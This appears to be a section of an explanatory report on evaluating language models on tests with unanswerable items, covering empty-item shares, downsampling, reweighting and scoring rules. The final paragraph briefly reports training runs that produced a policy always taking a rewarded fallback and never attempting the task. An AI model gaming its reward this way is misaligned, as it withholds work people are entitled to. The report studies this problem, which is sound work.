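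Rewording the instruction to write "none" changed the results by less than three points in the models that Eltahir and colleagues checked. Listing the empty reply as an option had a much larger effect on some models, though not always in the same direction. In the 2024 reading test, Llama 3 detected 43% of the missing answers when "none-of-them" was an option and 4% when only the instructions mentioned it, while Claude 3 detected 50% with the option and 62% with only the instructions.

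A reworded question has to keep the same meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied "Yes" to 23.5% of Hasan and colleagues' questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", and to 84.5% of those that used "not correct" or "not valid". The two forms are logically equivalent, but "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, so some of the increase may come from a reasonable reading of the question.

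As with the examples, comparing the answerable items with the empty ones shows what a change in wording did. With "none of these" listed as an option, Qwen3-8B declined 54% of the empty items but only 19% of the answerable ones. It could therefore often detect that an answer was missing, even though it had answered nearly every empty item in the pooled list.

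## Setting the share of empty items and removing the surplus

When a default reply of "none" scores too high on a test, the most direct fix is to remove some of the empty items. The models' replies and the scoring rule stay the same, so a test maker can work out beforehand how each score will change. It is harder to decide which items to remove and what share of empty items to aim for, and either decision can change which model ranks first.

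### How the score moves

Suppose a test has an empty share of π, and the test maker removes empty items at random until the share is t. The remaining empty items are a random sample of the old ones, so a model's accuracy on them, E, stays about the same. Its accuracy on the answerable items, A, doesn't change at all. The score was πE + (1−π)A and becomes tE + (1−t)A. Subtracting the old score from the new one gives

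**change in score = (t − π)(E − A)**

If t is lower than π, the first bracket is negative, so systems that do better on empty items than on answerable ones lose points, while those that do worse on empty items gain points. The always-empty baseline has the largest possible gap, E − A = 1, so its score falls the most, from π to t.

To reach the target, the test maker needs to know how many empty items to keep. With n answerable items and k empty ones, the empty share is k/(k + n). Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives

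**k = t·n / (1 − t)**

The table uses an example test with 700 empty items and 300 answerable ones. It shows the results at two target shares of empty items for two made-up models, a cautious one (E = 0.9, A = 0.5) and an eager one (E = 0.6, A = 0.85).

| Empty share | Empty items kept | Empty items removed | Items left in total | Always-empty baseline | Cautious model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
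| 0.7 (original) | 700 | 0 | 1,000 | 70% | 78% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 400 | 600 | 50% | 70% | 72.5% |
| 0.2 | 75 | 625 | 375 | 20% | 58% | 80% |

The cautious model's score falls 20 points from the top row to the bottom row, but its lead over the baseline grows from 8 points to 38. On the original test, the eager model scores below the baseline even though it gets 85% of the answerable items right.

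If a test has too few empty items, the test maker can reach a target share t by removing answerable items until m(1−t)/t remain, where m is the number of empty items. This wastes many questions when empty items are rare. CoQA, which is only 1.3% empty, would have to shrink from 127,000 questions to about 8,300 to reach a share of 20% (own calculation), so writing more empty items would make more sense there.

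The formula for the change in score doesn't apply to a pooled F1, which changes only when the test maker removes an empty item that the model had answered.

### Rankings that flip

Pavlović (2023), in *Extracting Psychological Indicators Using Question Answering*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to find sentences in Reddit comments that may point to one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness. If a comment had no such sentence for a given trait, the correct answer was empty. Pavlović trained three variants on data with 20%, 33% or 66% empty items and tested all three on the same 99,663 questions, of which 73,071 (73.3%) had empty answers.

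The last two columns of the table are own calculations from the published F1 scores.

| Empty share in training | F1 on answerable items | F1 on empty items | Published overall F1 | Overall F1 at 50% empty | Overall F1 at 20% empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.22 | 75.75 | 76.93 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| 33% | 83.69 | 82.82 | 83.05 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| 66% | 72.11 | 92.75 | 87.32 | 82.4 | 76.2 |

The published scores agree fairly well with the count of empty questions. Solving the weighted average for π gives 0.736 or 0.737 for every variant, against 0.733 from the count. (The study's conclusion swaps F1 and exact match for the 33% variant, but its results table has them the right way round.)

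The 66% variant leads by 4.3 points on the original mix and trails by 0.8 on an even one. The two lines cross where

**83.69 − 0.87π = 72.11 + 20.64π**

which gives a share of about 0.54. Below roughly 0.32, the 66% variant also falls behind the 20% variant and comes last.

Pavlović saw the problem without doing this calculation, and preferred the 33% variant because the evaluation set contained so many empty questions. The choice seems reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, because Pavlović ran each experiment only once and a lead of 0.8 points could easily be noise. The numbers do support the conclusion that the 66% variant's large lead came from the mix of questions. The 20% variant also looks weaker, since its 76.93 is less than four points above the score of an empty file.

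The share of empty items can also change how current models rank. In the radiology test by Sinha and McDonald, which is about 25% empty, LLaMA 4 Maverick came fifth of 13 models when the prompt had no worked examples. It would have come third on the answerable questions alone and ninth on a test that was half empty (own calculations from the published F1 scores and false-answer rates). Maverick answered 22.7% of the unanswerable questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 11.7%. That difference has little effect on the scores at 25% empty, where Sonnet 4.5 leads by 0.7 points, but at 50% its lead would be about 4 points.

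The top four models would keep the same order if 50% of the items were empty. The confidence intervals for the ten best overall scores overlap, so a change of a few ranks is weak evidence of a real difference. But Maverick's higher false-answer rate is statistically significant, and a larger share of empty items makes it visible.

### Choosing which items to remove

Random removal is the obvious method, and it keeps E the same on average, but any single draw can raise or lower a particular model's score. For the cautious model above, which gets 630 of the 700 empty items right, the choice of which 300 to keep typically moves the overall score by about 0.7 points (own calculation), enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

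Many researchers remove the surplus with a single random draw. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a study of how models handle analogies, describes tasks in which wrong pairings, such as a quotation paired with a speaker who didn't say it, far outnumber right ones. The study removed wrong pairings at random until the two groups were equal, with the random seed fixed at 42. A fixed seed lets others reproduce the draw but doesn't show how much the results would change with another seed. Repeating the draw with, say, 20 seeds and reporting the average and spread would take little effort, because nobody has to run the models again. The average over many draws approaches the score from reweighting all the items without removing any, which the next section covers.

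#### Caps within each question type

A test can have an acceptable overall share of empty items but too many or too few within a question type. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions about deaths and birthplaces, and 95% of the death questions are empty but only 5% of the birthplace questions are. Half of all the items are then empty. A program that replies "none" to every question about a death and guesses at every birthplace would get 95% of the empty items right by recognising only the type of question. Removing items at random from the whole test would leave much of this pattern in place.

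Capping the share of empty items within each type removes surpluses that the overall share can hide. In the 2025 knowledge-base contest, the empty share was 23% overall but 57% for city of death. A cap of 20% for each relation would keep 10 of the 57 empty city-of-death rows and 14 of the 43 empty stock-exchange rows, and would remove no land-neighbour rows. The overall floor would fall from 0.23 to about 0.08.

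On city of death, replying "no answer" to every item would then score 0.19 instead of 0.57. The winner would drop from 0.56 to 0.29, which is ten points above that baseline instead of one point below it. The second-placed system would score 0.26 and overtake the third-placed one at 0.23, because it found eight correct cities and the other found only three. The last-placed system would still be level with the baseline. These scores are this report's own calculations from the estimated replies, and with only 10 empty rows left, the real scores would depend a good deal on which rows were drawn.

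#### Removal with an integer program

Caps are hard to set by hand when an item belongs to several groups. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *FitAQA*, with a test in which models watch exercise videos and judge a person's form. Each multiple-choice question asks what is visible, such as how high the arms go, and one option always describes correct form. A model can fall back on this option much as it would on an empty answer, though it isn't strictly one. After experts had checked the answers, correct form was the right option for 79.2% of 19,077 items.

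Zheng and colleagues chose the items to keep with a mixed-integer linear program. In such a program, each item i can have a variable xᵢ that is 1 if the item stays and 0 if it goes, and a solver searches for the best set of values that obeys a list of constraints. The constraints were:

- Every video keeps at least one item and at most four, so 1 ≤ Σxᵢ ≤ 4 over the items for that video.
- If an option is the right answer to a question for at least one video, at least one such item stays. So Σxᵢ ≥ 1 for every observed pair of question and right answer.
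- An over-represented answer can't exceed a limit set relative to the other answers to the same question.

Among the selections that satisfy these constraints, the program favours those that spread the items over many questions and answers.

After the removal, 2,562 items remained, and the share with correct form fell to 41.1%. The remaining items still covered all 1,976 videos and 288 questions. Randomly removing items down to the same number would have lost about a quarter of the videos (own calculation, assuming that each video had the same number of items).

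The constraints meant discarding many more items, though. Removing only correct-form items, at random, would have reached 41.1% with about 6,700 items left. The program also discarded roughly 60% of the items that showed a fault, presumably to satisfy the limits on questions and videos (own calculations). The larger set would be better for a precise overall score, but the one that Zheng and colleagues built is probably better for comparing models across exercises and types of fault.

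Each question also has a yes-or-no partner that asks whether the person performs that aspect correctly. The table uses the published precision and recall to estimate how the models would have scored on these questions before the removal. It assumes that their accuracy on each kind of item would have been the same before the removal as after it, which is only roughly true because the program didn't remove items at random. All values except those in the first column of figures are this report's own calculations.

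| Model | Faults found | Correct form recognised | Accuracy, 41.1% correct form | Accuracy, 79.2% correct form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 38% | 63% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 73% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6% | 87% | 46% | 72% |
| Always replies "correct" | 0% | 100% | 41% | 79% |

On the original mix, the three models would have ranked in the opposite order. The model that misses more than four in five faults would have scored highest, and a program that processed no video would have outscored all three.

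### What removal costs

#### Precision

Removing items makes scores less certain. In the example with 700 empty and 300 answerable items, the standard error of the cautious model's E rises from 1.1 points with all 700 empty items to 1.7 with 300 and 3.5 with 75. The standard error of its overall score doubles, from 1.2 points on the original test to 2.4 when 20% of the items are empty.

Discarding empty items causes little of that doubling. At a 20% empty share, the score depends mainly on the 300 answerable items, which are all the test ever had. If the test maker had kept all 700 empty items and given them less weight, the standard error would still be 2.3 points (own calculations). A test maker who wants a precise score at a low empty share should therefore spend money on more answerable items.

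#### Coverage

Balancing can also remove whole topics. In an early example, SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues dropped articles that had no unanswerable questions, which shrank the development set from 48 articles to 35 and the test set from 46 to 28. This removed answerable questions rather than surplus empty items. The test set kept 4,530 of the 9,533 answerable questions from the first version of SQuAD, although a separate filter for careless workers had removed some of the missing ones.

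If all 9,533 answerable questions had stayed, the always-empty baseline would have scored about 31 instead of 48.9 (own calculation). Dropping whole articles also removed a hint from the test set that remains in the training set. There, 157 of the 442 articles have no unanswerable questions, so a system could learn that certain topics always have an answer.

A strict balancing rule may delete an entire category. For *AGQA*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala (2021) generated 192 million questions about 9,600 videos of everyday activities and cut them to 3.9 million. They balanced the answers first within each broad type of reasoning and then within narrow categories, such as questions on whether someone lay on a bed or the floor first. For two-answer questions, they deleted questions with the more common answer until both answers were equally frequent. For open questions, they deleted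 questions with common answers until the most frequent fifth of the answers covered at most 30% of the questions.

They deleted every category that had only one possible answer, because trimming could not balance it. Applying the same rule to a test with empty items would delete any question type that never has an answer, so a model that invents answers to those questions would go unnoticed.

#### Difficulty

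Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also changed the mix of question forms. Their program had generated 131 million questions that ask the model to verify a statement and only 2.2 million open questions, which are harder. Balancing left 0.59 million verification questions and 1.98 million open ones, raising the open questions' share of the whole set from about 1% to half. The change was deliberate, and the paper describes the balanced set as more difficult.

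The mix of question forms has a large effect on scores. HCRN, one of the best video models of the time, scored 47.4% on the balanced set. With the same accuracy on each form, it would have scored about 69% on the original mix (own calculation). Someone who saw only the two totals might attribute the whole drop to the removal of lucky guesses, although about 22 points of it would come from the harder mix of questions.

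In other tests, a change like this can happen by accident. If long documents contain more empty items than short ones, removing empty items at random also makes the average document shorter. Deleting near-duplicates first, which seems harmless, may leave the stranger and harder items behind. A simple check is to compare several models' E on the kept items with their E on all the empty items. If most of the models move in the same direction by more than the spread between random draws, the removal has changed the difficulty. (Whether the kept items are any good is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

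Researchers sometimes rebalance a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, which changes the model as well as the test. In *SWE2*, Mou, Ye and Lee (2020) did this with a hate speech detector, where ordinary messages correspond to empty items. They reduced the ratio of ordinary to hateful messages from 5:1 to 1:1. Accuracy fell from 0.975 to 0.953, while F1 on the hateful messages rose from 0.921 to 0.953.

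If the 1:1 detector had kept the same error rates on the 5:1 mix, its F1 on hateful messages would have been about 0.87 (own calculation). The detector that Mou and colleagues trained on the 5:1 data scored 0.921, so it had apparently learned to flag messages less readily. They also adjusted the class weights in training to suit the ratio. Results like these can't show how rebalancing a test affects a fixed model's score, because the model changed along with the data.

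### Choosing the target share

Researchers disagree about whether the share of empty items should be balanced (at or near 50%) or natural (close to the deployment share, which is the fraction of empty cases in real use).

#### The case for a balanced share

Differences between systems are easier to detect on a balanced test. Suppose two models have the same E, but one gets 60% of the answerable items right and the other 70%. A 1,000-item test that is 95% empty has only 50 answerable items, so their overall scores differ by half a point. The ten-point gap in A is about one standard error and could well be chance. On a balanced test of the same size, with 500 answerable items, the same gap is more than three standard errors (own calculations).

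Using equal numbers of empty and non-empty items also leaves developers little to gain from making a model abstain or answer by default. If 95% of the items were empty, a developer could raise almost any model's score by making it abstain more often, and if only 5% were empty, the developer could prevent the model from ever abstaining and lose very little.

#### The case for a natural share

The argument against balancing is that people will use the system on natural data, and a balanced test can badly misrepresent how well it will do there. Sabo, Elazar and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* about tests in which a system decides how two names in a sentence are related, for example whether a person works for a company. The system gets only a few examples of each relation, and the correct reply is "none of the above" if no listed relation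 fits.

In the first version of FewRel, a popular test, every item had a correct answer among the listed relations, and the best system reached 93.9% accuracy, above the human level. The second version made half of the items "none of the above", and the best score was about 80%. Sabo and colleagues then built a test from TACRED, a collection of sentences from news text. In their test, 97.5% of the items were "none of the above", and leading models' scores fell from around 80 F1 to around 30.

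The share of empty items alone could produce a drop this large. Suppose a system finds 80% of the relations, never confuses one with another, and invents a relation for 20% of the empty items. If F1 counts only the relations, the system scores 80 on a test with half empty items and 17 on one with 97.5% (own calculation). But Sabo and colleagues' test also includes pronouns and common nouns where FewRel has mostly names, makes some relations much rarer than others, and has far more varied empty items. So the drop doesn't measure the effect of the share alone.

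#### A system that is mostly wrong when it answers

The following example illustrates the danger of relying on a balanced test. Suppose a system correctly answers 90% of the answerable items and leaves the rest blank. It also leaves 90% of the empty items blank and invents answers to the other 10%.

On 1,000 items of which 500 are empty, the system gives 450 right answers and 50 invented ones, so nine out of ten of its answers are right. If 950 of 1,000 real cases are empty, it gives 45 right answers and 95 invented ones, so about two-thirds of its answers are wrong.

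Its accuracy is 90% in both cases. E and A are equal, so the formula for the change in score gives zero, and nothing in the overall score would warn the user. What has changed is the share of answers that are right, which is

**(1−π)A / [(1−π)R + π(1−E)]**

where R is the fraction of answerable items that the system answers, rightly or wrongly. For nine in ten answers to be right at 95% empty, this system could invent answers to only about 0.5% of the empty items instead of 10%.

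*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well citation-checking tools spot references that a language model has made up or garbled. A sound reference is the empty case, since the tool should report nothing. In the main test set, 54% of the references were faulty, but Kim and colleagues consider about 2% realistic for papers submitted to a conference.

GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the sound ones. About 71% of its flags on the test set were right. If only 2% of references were faulty, 4% of its flags would be right and the rest would wrongly accuse authors (own calculations). At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the highest precision of the independent tools, with only about 16% of its flags right. These are older models, but a newer one with the same error rates would have the same precision.

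#### When one test can serve both purposes

*HALLMARK* also contains evidence for the other side. Kim and colleagues found that the order of the tools by precision hardly changes as the rate of faulty references goes from 1% to 5%. The reason is that

**odds that a flag is right = odds that a reference is faulty × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)**

The first factor is the same for every tool, so it cancels in a comparison of two tools. Both rates from a balanced test are therefore enough to rank tools by precision at any share of empty items, and to predict each tool's precision when the share in deployment is known.

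This doesn't extend to other scores. On the test set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1 of the independent tools, at 0.893, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.627. If only 2% of references were faulty, Gemini would lead, with an F1 of about 0.24 to Sonnet's 0.19 (own calculation). The choice of tool also depends on more than precision. Out of 1,000 references with 20 faulty ones, Sonnet would flag about 176 and miss two faulty ones, while Gemini would flag about 59 and miss ten. A conference with plenty of reviewers might reasonably choose Sonnet.

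Converting from one share to another also assumes that E and A stay the same, which may not hold if the natural empty items are easier or harder than those in the test. Checking this requires a sample of natural cases. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of how models apply rules and justify their decisions, includes the full natural collection of model responses for studying how common each error is, and balanced subsets of it for comparing and training automatic evaluators. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise planned to release their unbalanced questions with the balanced ones.

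#### What counts as natural

The natural share of empty items can depend on which relations are tested. With all 41 of TACRED's relations, 78.6% of its test items are "none of the above". Sabo and colleagues kept 10 relations for testing, which raised the share to 94.8% because items with any other relation now counted as empty. Each round of the test used only some of those 10, which raised it to 97.5%. The sentences stayed the same throughout, so a user who cares about 41 relations and one who cares about five would have very different deployment shares for the same text.

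Pavlović's 73% share of empty items has a similar origin. The evaluation set has almost exactly five questions per comment, one for each trait, across 20,000 comments, so most of the empty items exist because every comment gets every question. If someone used the system to ask every question about similar comments, 73% would be the natural share, and the 66% variant that Pavlović rejected would be better by overall F1.

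For comparing models, a share near 50% seems the better default, as long as the test maker also reports E and A. Readers who know their own deployment share can then calculate the score that applies to them. If a test has one clear use and a well-measured deployment share, the natural share is the better choice for the headline score. Either way, the test maker should fix the target before seeing any results, because in Pavlović's study the choice between 50% and 60% would have determined which model won.

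The surplus empty items are worth keeping in a separate file. If a model invents no answers on m empty items, its true rate of invented answers could still be as high as about 3/m, at 95% confidence. A 20% target leaves 75 empty items, so that limit is 4%. With the original 700 it is 0.4%, which is just low enough to show that, when 95% of cases are empty, nine in ten of the example system's answers would be right.

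## Choosing a score that does not reward silence

Instead of removing items, a test maker can keep them all and change the score. To compare the options, take the earlier 1,000-item test with 700 empty items, and set the always-empty baseline beside two made-up systems:

- A system that always answers gets 240 of the 300 answerable items right and invents an answer to every empty item.
- A competent system leaves 630 of the 700 empty items blank and invents answers to the other 70. Of the 300 answerable items, it gets 210 right, gets 30 wrong and leaves 60 blank. Its E is therefore 0.9 and its A is 0.7.

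### Different scores for the same replies

The simplest option is to report E and A separately. Replying "none" more often raises E but tends to lower A, so a default reply can't improve both. Two numbers don't always give a ranking, though, because one system may have the higher E and another the higher A. Two kinds of average combine them:

**balanced accuracy = (E + A) / 2**

**harmonic mean = 2EA / (E + A)**

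Other scores look only at the decision to answer or leave an item blank. Cohen's kappa compares the model's decisions with the correct ones and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

**kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)**

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the decision was correct, and pₑ is the share expected if the model had placed the same number of blanks at random. The competent system leaves 690 items blank and answers 310. It decides correctly on 630 empty and 240 answerable items, so pₒ is 0.87. pₑ is 0.69 × 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.3, or 0.576, which gives a kappa of 0.69.

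Khalil and Mourad reported F1 with "empty" as the positive class for their contest entry. On this measure, the competent system scores 2 × 630 / (690 + 700), or 0.91.

The last column of the table shows the competent system's results on a test with 200 empty items and 800 answerable ones, assuming its behavior on each kind of item does not change.

| Score | Always empty | Always answers | Competent | Competent, 20% empty |
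|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| E (empty items only) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A (answerable items only) | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean of E and A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| F1 for "empty" | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Plain accuracy, kappa and F1 change with the share of empty items. The other scores don't, because they use only E and A. F1 for "empty" is the worst choice for this purpose, because a system that always replies "no answer" scores 0.82. That system scores 0 on kappa at any share, but the competent system's kappa would drop to 0.39 if 95% of the items were empty, so kappa scores are hard to compare between tests with different empty shares. Kappa and F1 also don't count the competent system's 30 wrong answers as errors,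 because it was right to attempt those items.

#### Balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this score for choosing a judge, a model that labels other models' responses, for example as breaking a safety rule. A response that breaks no rule is the judge's empty case. Suppose the judge detects a fraction d of the violations and wrongly flags a fraction f of the acceptable responses. If the true share of violations is x, the judge reports

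**y = d·x + f·(1 − x)**

The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by d − f. This factor, known as Youden's J, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the true difference.

In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). A judge that never flagged anything would score 0.917 on plain accuracy, higher than both (own calculation).

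The other example is less convincing. Judge A beats judge B by 0.61 to 0.60 because it catches 50 of 200 violations and B catches 40, but A also wrongly flags 20 responses, while B wrongly flags none. A's lead could easily be due to chance, and some users would prefer B anyway.

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the best judge for ranking models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew d and f at random between 0 and 1, which made about half the judges worse than guessing, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to real judges.

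Their argument concerns yes-or-no labels, where always giving the same label scores 0.5, whichever label it is. On a test where answers must also be correct, a system that always answers scores A/2, which reaches 0.5 only if it gets every answerable item right. A system that never answers still scores 0.5, so it can rank higher, as in the table.

#### The harmonic mean

Both defaults get zero under the harmonic mean. It equals balanced accuracy minus a penalty for the gap between E and A:

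**harmonic mean = balanced accuracy − (E − A)² / [2(E + A)]**

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this score on 3,400 worked solutions to maths problems. A model had to identify the earliest wrong step or reply that there was none, so a solution with no errors is an empty item. They call the score F1, but it combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors rather than precision and recall.

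Their data show why a score that doesn't depend on the empty share is useful. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but experts then found faulty steps in many of the solutions with right answers. As a result, 48% of the solutions were fault-free for the easiest problems and 24% for the hardest, and a model could match those percentages in plain accuracy by always replying "no answer".

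On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small and now old model, accepted every error-free solution but found only 7.7% of the errors. Its plain accuracy was about 52% and its balanced accuracy about 54% (own calculations), while the harmonic mean of these two rates, 100% and 7.7%, was 14.3%.

The harmonic mean can penalize a large gap between E and A too harshly. On the same problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B found 15.5% of the errors and never rejected a sound solution, while Qwen2.5-7B found 40.6% but wrongly rejected two-thirds of the sound solutions. Qwen2.5-7B has the higher harmonic mean, 36.5% to 26.8%, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the higher balanced accuracy, about 58% to 37% (own calculation). A teacher who wants few false alarms would choose Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Publishing E and A next to the combined score, as ProcessBench does, lets readers see such cases.

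#### Which kind of chance kappa removes

Papers use the name kappa for more than one correction. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) sets the chance level to 1/M for a question with M options, so random guessing scores zero. It then replaces the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", so that option is always correct.

A program that always chose the "no answer" option would get a kappa of 1 on the altered questions (own calculation). This correction removes the benefit of random guessing but not of a constant reply. That flaw did little harm in the experiment because the models tended to avoid the option. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it in only 9% of the English questions from MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. If pₑ were computed from the model's own replies, the constant program would get 0/0, which at least shows that the test can't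 assess it.

### Weighting items instead of deleting them

A test maker who wants a particular empty share t can give each item a weight:

**weight of an empty item = t / π**

**weight of an answerable item = (1 − t) / (1 − π)**

The weighted average is then tE + (1−t)A, which equals the average score under random downsampling. For a 50% target on the 1,000-item test, each empty item counts 0.71 times and each answerable item 1.67 times. The competent system scores 0.80. This is its balanced accuracy, which gives the two types of item equal total weight.

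With reweighting, the score does not depend on which empty items are randomly kept, as it does with downsampling. Reweighting is also slightly more precise. The competent system's score has a standard error of 1.4 points with reweighting and 1.6 points after downsampling to 300 empty items.

With E and A, readers can set t to the share in their own deployment. If they also know how often the system answers answerable items, correctly or not, they can recompute kappa and F1 for "empty".

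*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to answer from retrieved text or say that the text is insufficient, reports both plain and balanced accuracy. On 1,200 answerable and 251 unanswerable questions about scientific papers, Qwen3-4B has higher plain accuracy than DeepSeek-chat (72.5% versus 69.8%). But it gets only 42.2% of the unanswerable questions right, compared with DeepSeek-chat's 72.1%, and its balanced accuracy is about ten points lower. If each model's accuracy on each type of question stayed the same, DeepSeek-chat would have the higher plain accuracy once about 24% of the questions were unanswerable (own calculation).

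The share of empty items can easily change. Zhao and colleagues count a question as unanswerable when the search step fails to find the evidence, so a worse search tool produces more empty items from the same questions. Someone choosing a model for a system whose search often fails would do better to look at the recomputed score than at the published total.

Readers can also use the separate accuracies to check the balanced accuracy. The table lists 38.41% for TrustAlign-7B, one of the comparison models, but its two accuracies, 33.67% and 88.45%, average 61.06%. DeepSeek-chat's balanced accuracy is also wrong; it is printed as 69.57% but should be 70.72%.

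Recomputing a score for a new share of empty items assumes that the system stays the same. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a related result for models that must decide whether to trust a supplied text. Plotted against the share of reliable texts, the score of any fixed policy is a straight line, while the best achievable score is a curve that never falls below any of those lines. Likewise, the recomputed score can understate how well the system would score after its builder refitted the threshold for answering.

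#### When to remove items anyway

If each item requires a long agent run or an expert grader, it makes sense to drop surplus empty items before the test starts, because items with reduced weight still have to be run and graded. Removal is also safer if other people will download the file, since they may ignore the weights and compute plain accuracy. Duplicates and badly written items should be removed too, because giving them less weight only hides the problem.

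Very large weights are risky because a few labelling mistakes could noticeably change the score. On CoQA, where 1.3% of the questions are empty, empty questions would each have to count about 38 times to reach a 50% share. Collot and colleagues give a similar warning about balanced accuracy when some classes are rare and their labels are noisy.

Like random removal, an overall weight does not remove differences between question types. In the earlier example of deaths and birthplaces, the program that recognises only the question type has a balanced accuracy of 95% in deciding whether to answer, but 50% within each type. Test makers should therefore compute the score, or set the weights, separately for each type.

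### Charging for wrong answers

A different approach is to give a point for a right answer, nothing for a blank and a penalty for a wrong answer. Silence then earns exactly zero, whatever the empty share. If the penalty is c points and the answer has a probability p of being right, answering pays off on average when

**p > c / (1 + c)**

#### Correct minus wrong

With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, and a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. On the 1,000-item test, the competent system gives 210 right answers and 100 wrong ones, including 70 invented ones, so it averages 0.11 per item. The system that always answers averages −0.52.

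The penalty matters because two systems can have the same accuracy but do very different amounts of harm. In one of Pham and Tran's experiments, a model received texts with a planted error, on questions it could answer correctly without any text. It gave wrong answers 20% of the time with a plain prompt and 70% of the time with AdaCAD, a method that pushes the model towards the supplied text. Accuracy hardly separates the two, at 11 to 13%, but correct minus wrong is about −8 points for the plain prompt and −58 for AdaCAD (own calculation).

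This score still depends on the empty share. If W is the fraction of answerable items that a system gets wrong, it earns

**(1−π)(A − W) − π(1−E)**

The competent system would score 0.46 instead of 0.11 if only 20% of the items were empty. Even a perfect system would score 0.30 on the original test, because correct "no answer" replies earn no credit. Test makers should publish this maximum score with the system's score.

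Always replying "none" earns zero only if the scorer never credits that reply. If "none" gains a point when right and loses one when wrong, the always-empty baseline earns 2π − 1, or 0.40 on this test, where π is the share of empty-answer items. One solution is to score "There is no answer" as an answer and give zero for "I don't know". Always replying "I don't know" would then earn zero whatever the share of empty-answer items, and weighting the items to an even split would remove the reward for always replying "There is no answer".

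#### Negative marking in multiple choice

For a question with N options, a common penalty is 1/(N−1). A random guess is right with probability 1/N, so on average it earns

**1/N − [(N−1)/N] × [1/(N−1)] = 0**

With four options, the penalty for a wrong answer is a third of a point. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 25%. The rule removes the reward for blind guessing but gives a model little reason to abstain when its confidence is only slightly above that.

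*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied this rule to 31 models on three multiple-choice tests, and the resulting ranking was close to the ranking by ordinary accuracy. The models rarely abstained on the two easier tests. Applying the rule still showed that GPT-5 models seldom abstained, while Command-R+, a weaker open-weight model, often did.

The same paper tested confidence-based marking, in which the model rates its confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points respectively, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. Medium confidence is the best choice when the estimated chance of being right is between 67% and 80%, and high confidence is best above 80% (own calculation). This scheme rewards accurate confidence ratings, but a wrong low-confidence guess loses no points, so there is no incentive to leave an item blank.

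#### When silence beats a trained system

A large penalty can make silence very hard to beat. In October 2026, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B to answer or say "I don't know". They also trained a separate selector that decides whether to show the model's answer. For a required confidence τ, the score is

- 1 − τ for a right answer,
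- −τ for a wrong answer,
- 0 for abstaining.

This is a rescaled version of the penalty rule with c = τ/(1−τ), so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p is above τ. Every question had a reference answer, so abstaining never earned credit.

The scores here are averages of results at two thresholds, τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85. On TriviaQA, the selector scored 0.042 and a simpler confidence filter scored 0.024. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, every trained method scored below zero. The selector scored highest of these, at −0.012, while the original model with a prompt about the threshold scored −0.279.

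The selector had some ability to pick out correct answers, but not enough for such strict thresholds. At τ = 0.65, it answered 14.7% of the questions and was right on 54% of those. At τ = 0.85, it answered 4.3% and was right on 66%.

Some of the shortfall came from grading, because the scorer accepted only exact matches with the listed answers. After a partial human review, the selector's score rose to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006. The study therefore doesn't establish that the selector did better or worse than always abstaining on Natural Questions. Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA, so the result mainly shows that it transferred poorly.

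Rewarding abstention directly can also go wrong in training. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c between 0 and 1 for a safe fallback, such as abstaining. These rewards are Terven and colleagues' scores plus c, so always falling back earns c instead of zero. In a maze task with c = 0.4, two standard training methods soon produced a policy that always took the fallback and never tried to reach the goal.

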